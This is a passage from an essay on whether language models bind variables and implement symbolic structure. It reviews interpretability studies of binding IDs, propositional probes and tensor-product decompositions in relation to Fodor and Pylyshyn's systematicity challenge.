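A shared tag could be a label, an index or a variable. A *label* only marks items as belonging together, like matching stickers on two suitcases. An *index* picks out one object, and the model collects information about that object under it. A *variable* stands for a role that different objects can fill in turn.

The idea of an index comes from research on vision. Pylyshyn, Fodor's co-author in the attack on connectionism, ran experiments in which people watched identical dots move around a screen after some of them had flashed. People could keep track of about four of the dots that had flashed. Because the dots looked the same and kept changing places, no description such as "the red one" or "the one on the left" would have identified them for long. Pylyshyn concluded that vision has a small number of indexes that follow objects without describing them, much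 as a pointing finger can.

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed in 1992 that people also collect an object's properties in a temporary *object file*. In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside shapes, the shapes moved, and a letter then appeared in one of them. People named this letter faster if it had appeared in that shape before, so the information had travelled with the object. A file can stay open while its contents change, as when onlookers take something in the sky for a bird, a plane and then Superman. In *What Is an Object File?*, Green and Quilty-Dunn argue that a file has separate slots for different kinds of features, such as colour and shape, and uses a separate symbol for each feature.

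The label reading makes two predictions that the others don't. First, a pure label can't distinguish two attributes of the same kind, so a model should confuse Jose's birthplace with his home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui's results count against this prediction. Second, if labels are a form of association, they might attach better to items that the model already associates with each other, whereas neither an index nor a variable should depend on what it is attached to.

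Some evidence supports that second prediction. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) measured how well the tags on different words match in Tulu 2 13B. They gave it texts that stated the genders of two people with different jobs. Their measure matched jobs to the correct genders more often when the text fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. Either stereotypes affect the tags themselves, as the researchers think, or the measure also picks up some of the words' meaning.

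The index reading predicts that a person will keep the same tag throughout the text, whatever the text calls her. If the tag only marked items in the same clause, "apples" in a later sentence about Carol would get a new tag. Feng and colleagues report that expressions for the same entity share the same tags. Their method also works fairly well on stories that introduce Carol by name and then say that "she" is fond of apples. In these stories, the tag has to connect the apples to Carol through the pronoun, which a label for clauses would not do.

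To test for a variable, we need a text in which a role passes from one person to another. Suppose Ann is the captain of a team and the captain carries the flag, and then Joe replaces Ann as captain. If the flag has Ann's index, it should stay with her unless the model does some further reasoning, whereas if it is tied to a variable for the captain, it should pass to Joe as soon as he takes the role. None of the binding experiments uses a text like this. They give people tags and then ask about those same people, so each tag stays with the same person throughout.

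On the present evidence, I think "index" is the best description of the tags. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui's grid resembles the object files that Green and Quilty-Dunn describe, with one coordinate for whose file it is and another for the slot. But unlike Pylyshyn's indexes, which don't describe their objects at all, a tag based on an order index contains the information that Bob came second. The tag also picks out something in a text and has no contact with Bob himself.

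Some philosophers would say the label reading is right about language models in general. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if these models think at all, they think only by association. On one account of inference they discuss, from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a transition between thoughts is an inference only if it follows a rule that applies because of the thoughts' structure. For example, the rule might lead from F(x) and "if F(x), then G(x)" to G(x), whatever x is.

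Such a rule works only if the system can recognise the same x in both premises. A shared tag could make this possible, and LLaMA 65b did use its tags in a short chain of reasoning about Elizabeth's favourite colour. But following a rule takes more than recognising the same x, and Gottlieb and colleagues argue mainly from how one can change a model's transitions, not from what is inside the model. The tags therefore remove one possible reason for their view but do not refute it.

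### Reading statements out of a model

If a model's vectors contain something like sentences, it should be possible to read them out. Feng and colleagues tried to do this with *propositional probes*. Each of their texts gives the country, favourite food and job of each of two people. The probes are meant to recover all six facts from the vectors, in the form LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

An ordinary probe would need a separate category for every possible statement. Theirs builds statements from parts:

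1. Four simple probes examine the vector at every token. One detects names and the others detect countries, foods and jobs. Each reports which word it has found, or that it has found nothing.
2. A *binding similarity* score measures how well the tags at two tokens match.
3. For every country, food or job, the method picks the name with the highest score and outputs a statement about the two.

The score is the difficult part, because Feng and Steinhardt had only been able to estimate differences between tags, which don't show how the tag on a name relates to the tag on a country. The new method starts with a text about two people. It moves the two names' tags to their midpoint and does the same for the two countries' tags, so the model can only guess. It then nudges the names' vectors apart along a direction $x$ and the countries' vectors apart along a direction $y$, and measures the average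 probability of the correct answer, $F(x, y)$.

Nudging only the names doesn't help, because the countries still have identical tags, and the same is true the other way round. Accuracy rises only when $x$ and $y$ match. The researchers therefore calculate how $F$ responds to both changes together:

$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

They break the matrix $H$ down into its main directions and keep the strongest 50 out of 5,120. If $U$ contains these directions and $S$ their strengths, the score for the vectors $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ at two tokens is

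$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

Swapping two people's values along these directions also swapped the countries the model matched to them, so the model uses the directions. This worked for any two people in a text about three, even though the researchers had found the directions with texts about two.

They built the probes with template sentences and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model directly. The table shows how often each method got all six facts right, with the average overlap between its statements and the correct ones in brackets. The overlap is the number of statements in both sets divided by the number in either.

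| Text | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |
| Short stories | 55% (0.90) | 93% (0.98) |
| Spanish stories | 26% (0.78) | 40% (0.78) |
| Template sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 98% (0.99) | 7% (0.49) |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% (0.68) | 0% (0.00) |

When the researchers replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the overlap on template sentences fell to 0.33. Giving all six attributes to the same person would produce the same score, because three statements would be right out of nine different statements across the two sets. So the simple probes can't match attributes to people without the tags. In the last two rows, the probes recover many of the facts even when the model's answers are wrong, so they aren't just predicting what the model is about to say.

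These results are good evidence that the model records which attributes belong to which person, but much weaker evidence that it records statements. The method outputs LivesIn whenever it finds a country, without checking for "lives in", because living somewhere is the only relation to a country in these texts. And because the method always picks the best-matching name, it would output LivesIn(Alice, France) even for "Alice has never lived in France".

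The method also can't represent the direction of a relation. Alice and Bob get the same score in either order, so even an extended version that paired people with people couldn't show who loves whom. This is partly the researchers' choice, because $H$ treats names and countries differently and the score discards that difference. They mention roles and fillers as future work.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used an earlier type of probe, in which the experimenters supplied the sentence even more directly. They turned each candidate fact into an English sentence, such as one about what a certain beaker contains, had the language model encode it, and compared the result with the text's vectors. In both cases, the probe puts information from the model into the form of a statement.

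### Sentences, maps and tables

To have the form as well, a model would need to meet the minimum that *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) gives for any language-like system. Such a system must have parts that work as subjects and predicates, ways of combining these into simple sentences, and ways of combining simple sentences into complex ones.

The tags provide subjects, and the relation part of a two-part tag may be the beginning of a predicate. In Leshinskaya and Webb's *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, a set of symposium summaries, Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson also report that some attention heads encode relations such as "is the opposite of" in the same way across languages and task formats, and that this affects the model's answers. But these are relations between words that the model learned in training, not facts about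 Alice that it has just read. The binding experiments provide no comparable evidence for complex sentences.

The tags' geometry seems to make them more like positions on a map than like words in a sentence. Nearby tags are easier to confuse than distant ones, and the binding similarity score is also graded. In a text about three people, the score didn't clearly separate the second from the third, and it partly reflected word order.

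But a graded medium doesn't make something a map. On a map, the distance between two points represents the distance between two places. The distance between Alice's tag and Bob's represents nothing about Alice and Bob, and at most reflects how far apart the two are mentioned in the text. A graded medium doesn't rule out a language either. Piccinini distinguishes the classical hypothesis, that thought uses discrete symbols like a digital computer's, from a nonclassical one, that representations have some of the structure of language but aren't digital. He argues that the evidence about brains supports the nonclassical version. Graded tags would be a problem for Fodor's classical version but not for the nonclassical one.

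The simplest possibility is a table with a row for each person, a column for each relation and one entry in each cell. A table fits the two-part tags well, and the propositional probes require nothing more. If the model has a table, it doesn't seem to store it in one place. Tang and colleagues did not find a complete record of the boxes' contents at the last token in either CodeLlama or Llama 3.1 70B. The cells would have to be spread over the words of the text, each cell with its own coordinates.

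Another possibility is that the model doesn't need to build sentences because the text it reads already contains them. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models owe their general reasoning ability to natural language, a symbolic system that they process with a non-symbolic architecture. On this view, the text could supply the sentence structure, and the tags would be notes that help the model find things in it. This fits the evidence that models go back to the original list when asked a question, instead of consulting an updated record.

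Different texts would help decide between these readings, such as one in which Ann sits to the left of Bob and Bob to the left of Carol. A map that places the three of them on a line also places Ann to the left of Carol. An experimenter could move Bob's vector along the relevant direction until it passed Carol's. If the model uses a map, this one change should reverse its answers about the order of Bob and Carol and leave its answers about Ann the same. If it uses a table or a list of sentences, each stored fact would need its own edit.

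Logical words separate sentences from maps and tables. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is a choice between two maps. An ordinary table has the same limitation, since no cell can record that either Alice lives in France or Bob lives in Thailand. To represent this, a model would need a mark for "or" that applies to two whole bindings. To represent "Alice doesn't live in France, but Bob does", it would need a mark for "not" that applies to one binding but not the other.

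The closest thing to a test of this so far is how CodeLlama removes objects. A sentence-like system would cancel only the statement that the pill is in Box 0. CodeLlama's removal mark works more like deleting the pill from every box, without the limited scope that "not" has in a sentence.

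## Does learned binding explain systematicity?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument could survive even if language models do bind variables, including in cases nobody has tested. They held that a network without constituents can't explain systematicity, and they would count a language model with real variables as a classical system built from network parts.

Smolensky built constituents into his networks, but training produced the tags and pointers in a language model. To explain why such a model is systematic, we therefore need to know why training produces them and whether it could have had a different result.

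### Roles for arbitrary words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama 3 70B continues simple patterns. Given "cat dog cat, sun map sun, pen cup", the model should answer "pen", because the first and third words of each group match (an ABA pattern). In an ABB pattern, such as "dog cat cat", the second and third words match. Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

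The words in each prompt were random, so associations between them were no help. The model still got 95 percent of the prompts right after seeing two examples of the pattern. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do most of the work:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it. In "cat dog cat", they attend to the first "cat". They seem to copy its place in the group instead of the word itself, which gives the third word the role A.
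2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the third word of each example. They predict that the next word will also have the role A.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word with the role A in the unfinished group, which is "pen".

The researchers tested whether the heads represent roles by using pairs of prompts with the same words in different patterns. The prompt above would be paired with "dog cat cat, map sun sun, cup pen". Its answer is also "pen", and its examples also end in "cat" and "sun", but these words now have the role B. Copying the output of the heads at "cat" and "sun" from the second prompt into the first pushed the model towards "cup", which is wrong in both prompts but would be right if the first prompt's pattern were ABB. If the heads represented only the words, the copying would have changed nothing.

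The heads were also necessary for the task. As Yang and colleagues disabled more of the heads in any one group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the less relevant heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

The roles were not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two groups of heads depended mostly on the role, but they were also somewhat more alike when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

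They think their results support one classicist claim, because the model seems to need some form of symbol processing, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. But they think the results count against the claim, made by Marcus and others, that symbol processing has to be built in.

### Varied data and narrow data

Researchers can't retrain Llama 3 70B on different kinds of text to see which kind produces these mechanisms. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb) therefore studies much smaller networks trained from scratch. One task was a simplified version of entity binding, in which a network given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should answer "tall". The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens instead of English words, with new pairings each time.

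The test for binding IDs was to swap, at the final token, the average vectors for questions about the first and second pairs. A network that uses binding IDs should then give the other entity's attribute.

| Network and training data | Swaps that changed the answer as predicted |
|---|---|
| Transformer, large vocabulary, any token in either role | 100% |
| Transformer, each token always an entity or always an attribute | 44% |
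| Transformer, vocabulary of five tokens | 23% |
| Network without attention, large vocabulary | 100% |

The vocabulary matters, probably because it determines how many different prompts are possible. Five tokens allow at most 800, few enough for a network to learn each answer separately. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows more than $10^{17}$, and the network was trained on only five million of them, so it had to learn something that applied to the rest.

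The second row of the table resembles ordinary language, where Alice is rarely an attribute and France is rarely the resident. Yet Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps in LLaMA 30b worked almost every time. Perhaps the variety of ordinary text makes up for these fixed roles, since a large model has to bind colours, foods and jobs as well as people and countries.

The result for the network without attention is surprising, because attention seems well suited to looking things up. But this network received all the tokens side by side, each in its own part of the input. The experiment shows that a network can learn to bind without attention, but not that it could do so if the tokens weren't kept separate. Li and Webb also don't know how this network carries out the task.

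### The same answers from different mechanisms

Li and Webb trained other networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then swapped the average vectors for the two roles at the third word, which should make the network follow the other pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the swap worked 98 percent of the time when every token could fill either role in training. It almost never worked when half the tokens were always A and the other half always B, although the network's accuracy on familiar data was near the maximum.

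This comparison is less direct than it looks because the accuracy figure comes from prompts in which the tokens kept their usual roles, while the swaps were done on prompts that reversed those roles. The networks did badly on the reversed prompts even without a swap.

A better comparison comes from networks whose tokens could fill either role. When networks with 100 tokens first reached 95 percent accuracy, the swap worked only 5 percent of the time if there were two patterns to learn, but 95 percent of the time if there were ten. With 50 tokens and two patterns, the swap didn't work at all at that stage, but it began to work after much more training. That network answered correctly long before its answers came to depend on these role vectors.

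When a swap fails, the network may still represent roles at another token or in a form that adding a vector can't change. But together with the failures on reversed prompts, these results are good evidence that networks can give the same correct answers in different ways.

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for people. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 simple sentences. A speaker might know what the 20 words mean and how to combine them, or might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. We couldn't tell which from her use of the 100 sentences. Evans proposed teaching her a new name in one sentence and seeing whether she understands it in others.

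Li and Webb ran a similar test with reversed prompts, which put a token in a role it never had in training. With a vocabulary of 100 and fully fixed roles, the networks failed. With a much larger vocabulary they passed, even though every token still had only one role in training, so they had apparently learned a rule that doesn't depend on which tokens fill the roles.

### The case for implementation

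A classicist can claim most of these findings as support. Yang and colleagues describe the last step in their circuit as *dereferencing*, the operation by which a computer goes from a variable to its value. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues describe the lookback in terms of pointers and addresses. These descriptions also predict what a model will do after an experimenter puts it into a state that no prompt would produce. For example, they predict that it will answer "cup" when both prompts call for "pen". If a program with variables correctly predicts the effects of changing a network's internal states, it is natural to say that the network runs that program. It doesn't matter for this argument that the model learned the program, because the dilemma concerns what the finished system is like.

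Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defend the language of thought on wider grounds in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They list six properties typical of such a language, including discrete constituents, roles independent of their fillers, and logical operators. They argue that these properties occur together in many areas of psychology, from perception to the reasoning of infants and animals. If they also occurred together in language models, finding variable binding would be a reason to expect the others. But properties that occur together in animals need not do so in a network trained to predict text, and the binding experiments provide little evidence of logical operators.

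The implementation claim also depends on the model's internal details, because a system implements a program only if its physical states correspond to the program's states and change as the program requires. Piccinini argues that facts about neurons can be evidence against a theory of the brain's algorithm, since an algorithm can't run without an architecture that can process its representations. In a language model, the relevant facts include that order indices become less distinct in the middle of a list, and that representations of roles carry some information about the words that fill them. If the model's successes depend on these features as well as its errors, the classical program leaves out part of the explanation, even if a classicist would call the features hardware faults.

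### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky has argued since 1988 that symbolic rules describe a network only approximately, just as a simple physical law may hold exactly only in a limiting case. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, presents evidence from language models. It tests whether tensor products can replace the vectors that networks compute.

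Their method, DISCOVER, needs a hypothesis about the roles and fillers in each input. For "cats chase dogs", these might be cats as subject, chase as verb and dogs as object. DISCOVER then learns a vector $f_i$ for each filler, a vector $r_i$ for each role, and a matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that are the same for every input, so that

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

is as close as possible to the network's own vector. If the network behaves the same way when this formula supplies its vectors, then the formula preserves the information that the network was using.

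The researchers did this for GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. With roles suited to each task, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

The researchers also used the formula to edit a sentence inside the model. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". This type of edit worked 98 percent of the time, and the average across 31 types, including changes to numbers in sums and functions in code, was 90 percent.

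Most of the edits covered many tokens and layers. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors at the word itself, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mainly at that word, with its role spread over the tokens after it, as we would expect in a model that processes text from left to right.

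These experiments also bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks with unrelated nodes for John as agent and John as patient. To test whether GPT-OSS is like this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations from DISCOVER, such as "scientist" as the subject, but included both parts in other combinations. If GPT-OSS had an unrelated vector for each combination, DISCOVER could do no better than chance on the missing ones. With three missing items to put in three places, for example, it would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic, so the model's vectors for familiar words in familiar roles must share parts.

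McCoy and colleagues call their view *limitivism*, meaning that a neural network approaches a symbol system in some limit, such as infinite training or size, but never quite becomes one. They point out that 90 percent of edits is far more than we would expect without symbolic structure, but less than from an exact symbol system.

Their most striking evidence comes from a decoder they trained to reconstruct a complex sentence from the vector at its full stop. The decoder's accuracy was 71 percent with vectors from a middle layer of GPT-OSS. When they gave it DISCOVER's vectors instead, accuracy rose to 96 percent, although the decoder had never seen such vectors in training. They conclude that the model's own vectors contain the exact structure in an imperfect form, and that DISCOVER tidied it up.

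This result fits the classicist view about as well. DISCOVER starts from a complete list of the words and their roles, so it can restore details that the model had lost by the time it reached the full stop. If removing the deviations only makes the sentence easier to recover, they look like noise, which classicism allows because a computer can run a program even with slightly unreliable memory. McCoy and colleagues accept that the deviations might be noise, but think it more likely that the deviations help the model combine strict rules with the looser, statistical side of language.

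To test this, researchers could replace the vectors with exact tensor products while the model handles idioms, ambiguous words and unusual contexts, then compare the results with replacements that are equally inaccurate but random. If making the vectors exact harms performance on these texts more than on arithmetic, the deviations help the model and the classical program doesn't fully explain its behavior.

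*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses symbols to describe the problem a system solves, which David Marr called the computational level, rather than the algorithm the system uses to solve it. Logic and grammar may be the best description of the problem without being the algorithm. Similarly, we need aerodynamics to explain why birds can fly, but a bird doesn't have to calculate lift.

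On this view, a network trained on language approximates a symbolic system because language is itself a symbolic system. Griffiths and colleagues argue that behaviour that used to count as evidence for symbolic algorithms no longer does, because networks now behave in similar ways. For example, in one study, about 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Defenders of symbolic algorithms will need new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of whether networks implement such algorithms.

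The editing experiments provide some of that evidence. McCoy, who co-wrote both papers, concludes with other colleagues that symbols matter in a network's internal processing as well as in its training. Their conclusion is compatible with what Griffiths and colleagues say about behaviour, but it makes it harder to argue that symbols belong only in the description of the problem.

### Binding without a guarantee

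Both views assume that the model's internal structure can explain systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, think this misses the point of the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking why there are no minds that understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store all four in a list. Its behaviour would be perfectly systematic, and for such a small language a list might even be the most efficient method. But if every speaker has exactly these four sentences, the list doesn't explain why, because a list could just as easily contain only three of them. The explanation has to include the fact that the sentences are made from *a*, *b* and *R*.

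A language model with binding IDs has an advantage over the list, because its representations have parts. But the same question arises about the parts. If nothing in a transformer guarantees that training will produce binding IDs, then being a transformer doesn't explain why a mind is systematic. Li and Webb's results support this premise, because the same architecture produced networks that could handle reversed roles and networks that couldn't, depending on the training data.

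McCoy and colleagues also argue that shared parts may not be enough. In word2vec, an older method for representing words, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is reported to be close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is only a table with an entry for each word. If "queen" had been missing from the training data, nothing would have moved its entry to the right place. Similarly, a network might represent every combination in its training data in terms of shared parts and still fail on a new one. They cite networks that were trained to interpret sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject, and that often made mistakes when it was the object.

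### A test of learned systematicity

Goodale and Mascarenhas direct most of their criticism at Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who claimed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on many tiny invented languages. Each prompt contained a few phrases with their translations into rows of coloured circles, and the network had to translate another phrase. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax blicket" means three red circles and "kiki" means a blue circle, then "kiki blicket" should mean three blue circles. The words' meanings changed from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't memorise them and had to work them out from the examples.

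Griffiths, Lake and colleagues say this kind of training gives a network an incentive to combine things in new ways and practice in doing so. They report that it helps even small networks infer and combine rules much as people do.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that had generalised best. They wrote 100 new phrases in the grammar that Lake and Baroni had used for their own tests, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of the phrases right and always got 25 wrong. Whether it got the other 24 right depended on which word stood for which colour, which should make no difference.

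One of Goodale and Mascarenhas's examples is a phrase of the form "*x* surround *y* after *z* thrice". "Surround" puts *x* on both sides of *y*, "thrice" repeats *z* three times, and "after" puts the second part before the first. The network succeeded when *x*, *y* and *z* were all the same new colour. When *x* was a familiar colour instead, it gave the intended answer only 46 percent of the time, or 64 percent when the examples came in random order. Counting answers that fit a second reading of the phrase, which Goodale and Mascarenhas are willing to accept, raises these figures to 70 and 86 percent.

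They compare this to a person who understands one sentence about Ann, Bill and Claire but is baffled by another with the same structure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two phrases aren't equally hard. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all blue, the correct answer is six blue circles, and a network that put them in the wrong order would still be right. The network may therefore have treated both phrases the same way and had the same trouble with each, even though the error showed only in the second. This makes the original success less impressive.

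The network's failures with repetition are harder to excuse. The rules in training produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating something any number of times in this range, though it did worse towards the upper end. It couldn't learn a word for repeating something nine times, or even once, which only requires copying. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without rules of length four, those networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although they had been trained on both shorter and longer rules. This closely resembles the failure Marcus described in networks trained only on even numbers.

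Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one small network on one task and didn't look at its internal mechanisms, so their results don't show how well binding IDs work. They also didn't test people on the new phrases, though they strongly doubt that people would make the same mistakes. But their experiments show that practice at combining things can produce a skill that doesn't extend beyond the range of that practice. A defender of learned systematicity would have to show that a language model's much wider training removes such limits rather than just moving them further out.

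### Classical systems have no guarantee either

The demand for a guarantee is a problem for classicists too. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has objected that a classical system can be unsystematic, so having constituents isn't enough to explain systematicity. In a footnote, Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a mental language with the terms *a*, *b* and *c* and a relation *I*, where *I(a, b, c)* means that *a* introduced *b* to *c*. Normally any term can go in any place, but a grammar could allow only *a* to come first. The system could then represent that Ann introduced Bill to Claire but not that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. It would still have constituents, and its processes would depend on how they are arranged.

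Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore claim only that classical systems are systematic *by default*. The restricted grammar needs an extra distinction between kinds of terms, and a theorist who proposed it would have to justify it. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that dissatisfaction with this answer led Phillips and Wilson in 2014 to look for a stricter version of the theory using category theory, a branch of mathematics.

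The appeal to defaults is reasonable, but it means the classicist must claim not only that minds have constituents but also that their grammars contain no unnecessary restrictions. This second claim needs its own support. A logician prefers the shorter definition because it is simpler, but evolution and learning don't necessarily produce simpler grammars. An animal might do perfectly well with a mental grammar in which only living things can fill the role of chaser.

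Once defaults are allowed, a trained network can have one too, namely the solution that training finds first and keeps. In Li and Webb's experiments, which solution came first depended on the data. With few tokens and few patterns, the networks started with a statistical shortcut, and with more variety they learned roles from the start. Network size also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50, role swaps didn't work at all in the usual 86-million-parameter network when it first reached 95 percent accuracy. In a network with about half a million parameters, they worked 96 percent of the time at the same accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

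Varied data and limited capacity could explain why a network is systematic, in the same sense that a simple grammar could explain it for a classical mind. If a network has to deal with far more combinations than it can store, it does best to represent their parts. Unlike the classical explanation, this one can be tested by changing the supposed cause. When Li and Webb made the data less varied, they got less systematic networks. Nobody has a comparable way to vary the simplicity of a person's mental grammar.

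A classicist can object that the variety had to come from somewhere. Li and Webb's prompts came from a program that filled the roles at random, and language models learn from text written by people who can already think systematically. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks show these human-like abilities only when they learn from data that symbolic systems produced. If language models are systematic because the people who wrote their training text are, the models don't explain why people think systematically.

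This is a good objection to using language models as a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't affect the explanation of the models themselves. Similarly, we can explain why a photograph resembles a face by describing light and film, even if we can't explain how the face came to look as it does.

Human systematicity might have a similar explanation if the world supplies enough variety by itself. A child sees dogs chase cats and cats chase dogs, and finds that almost anything she can push can also push her. So far, the evidence for this explanation is weak. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on as much language as a child hears, or on video recorded from a person's point of view, don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. They put a child's language experience at 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models learn from trillions. Having at least ten thousand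 times as much data may make up for the lack of a default that people get in some other way, such as an innate tendency to look for roles and fillers.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would also say that explaining systematicity by experience makes it too fragile, because they regarded it as a law, and a mind's training data could always have been different. But a regularity can hold for every mind we know of because of something all their environments share. The classical account and the account from varied data then disagree only about minds with an unusual history. If someone had met a word in only one role, she should be able to use it in the other at once on the classical account, whereas on the account from varied data that depends on how many other words she has met in both roles.

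Language models would be a good place to test this. A researcher could add invented names to the training text of a medium-sized model, using them only for the one who loves and never for the one who is loved. Most other names would appear in both roles in one version of the text, and mostly in one role in another version. If systematicity comes from varied training data, only the model trained on the first version should reliably understand an invented name in its new role. Swapping the role vectors at that name would then show whether the model had bound the name to the new role or reached the answer in some other way.
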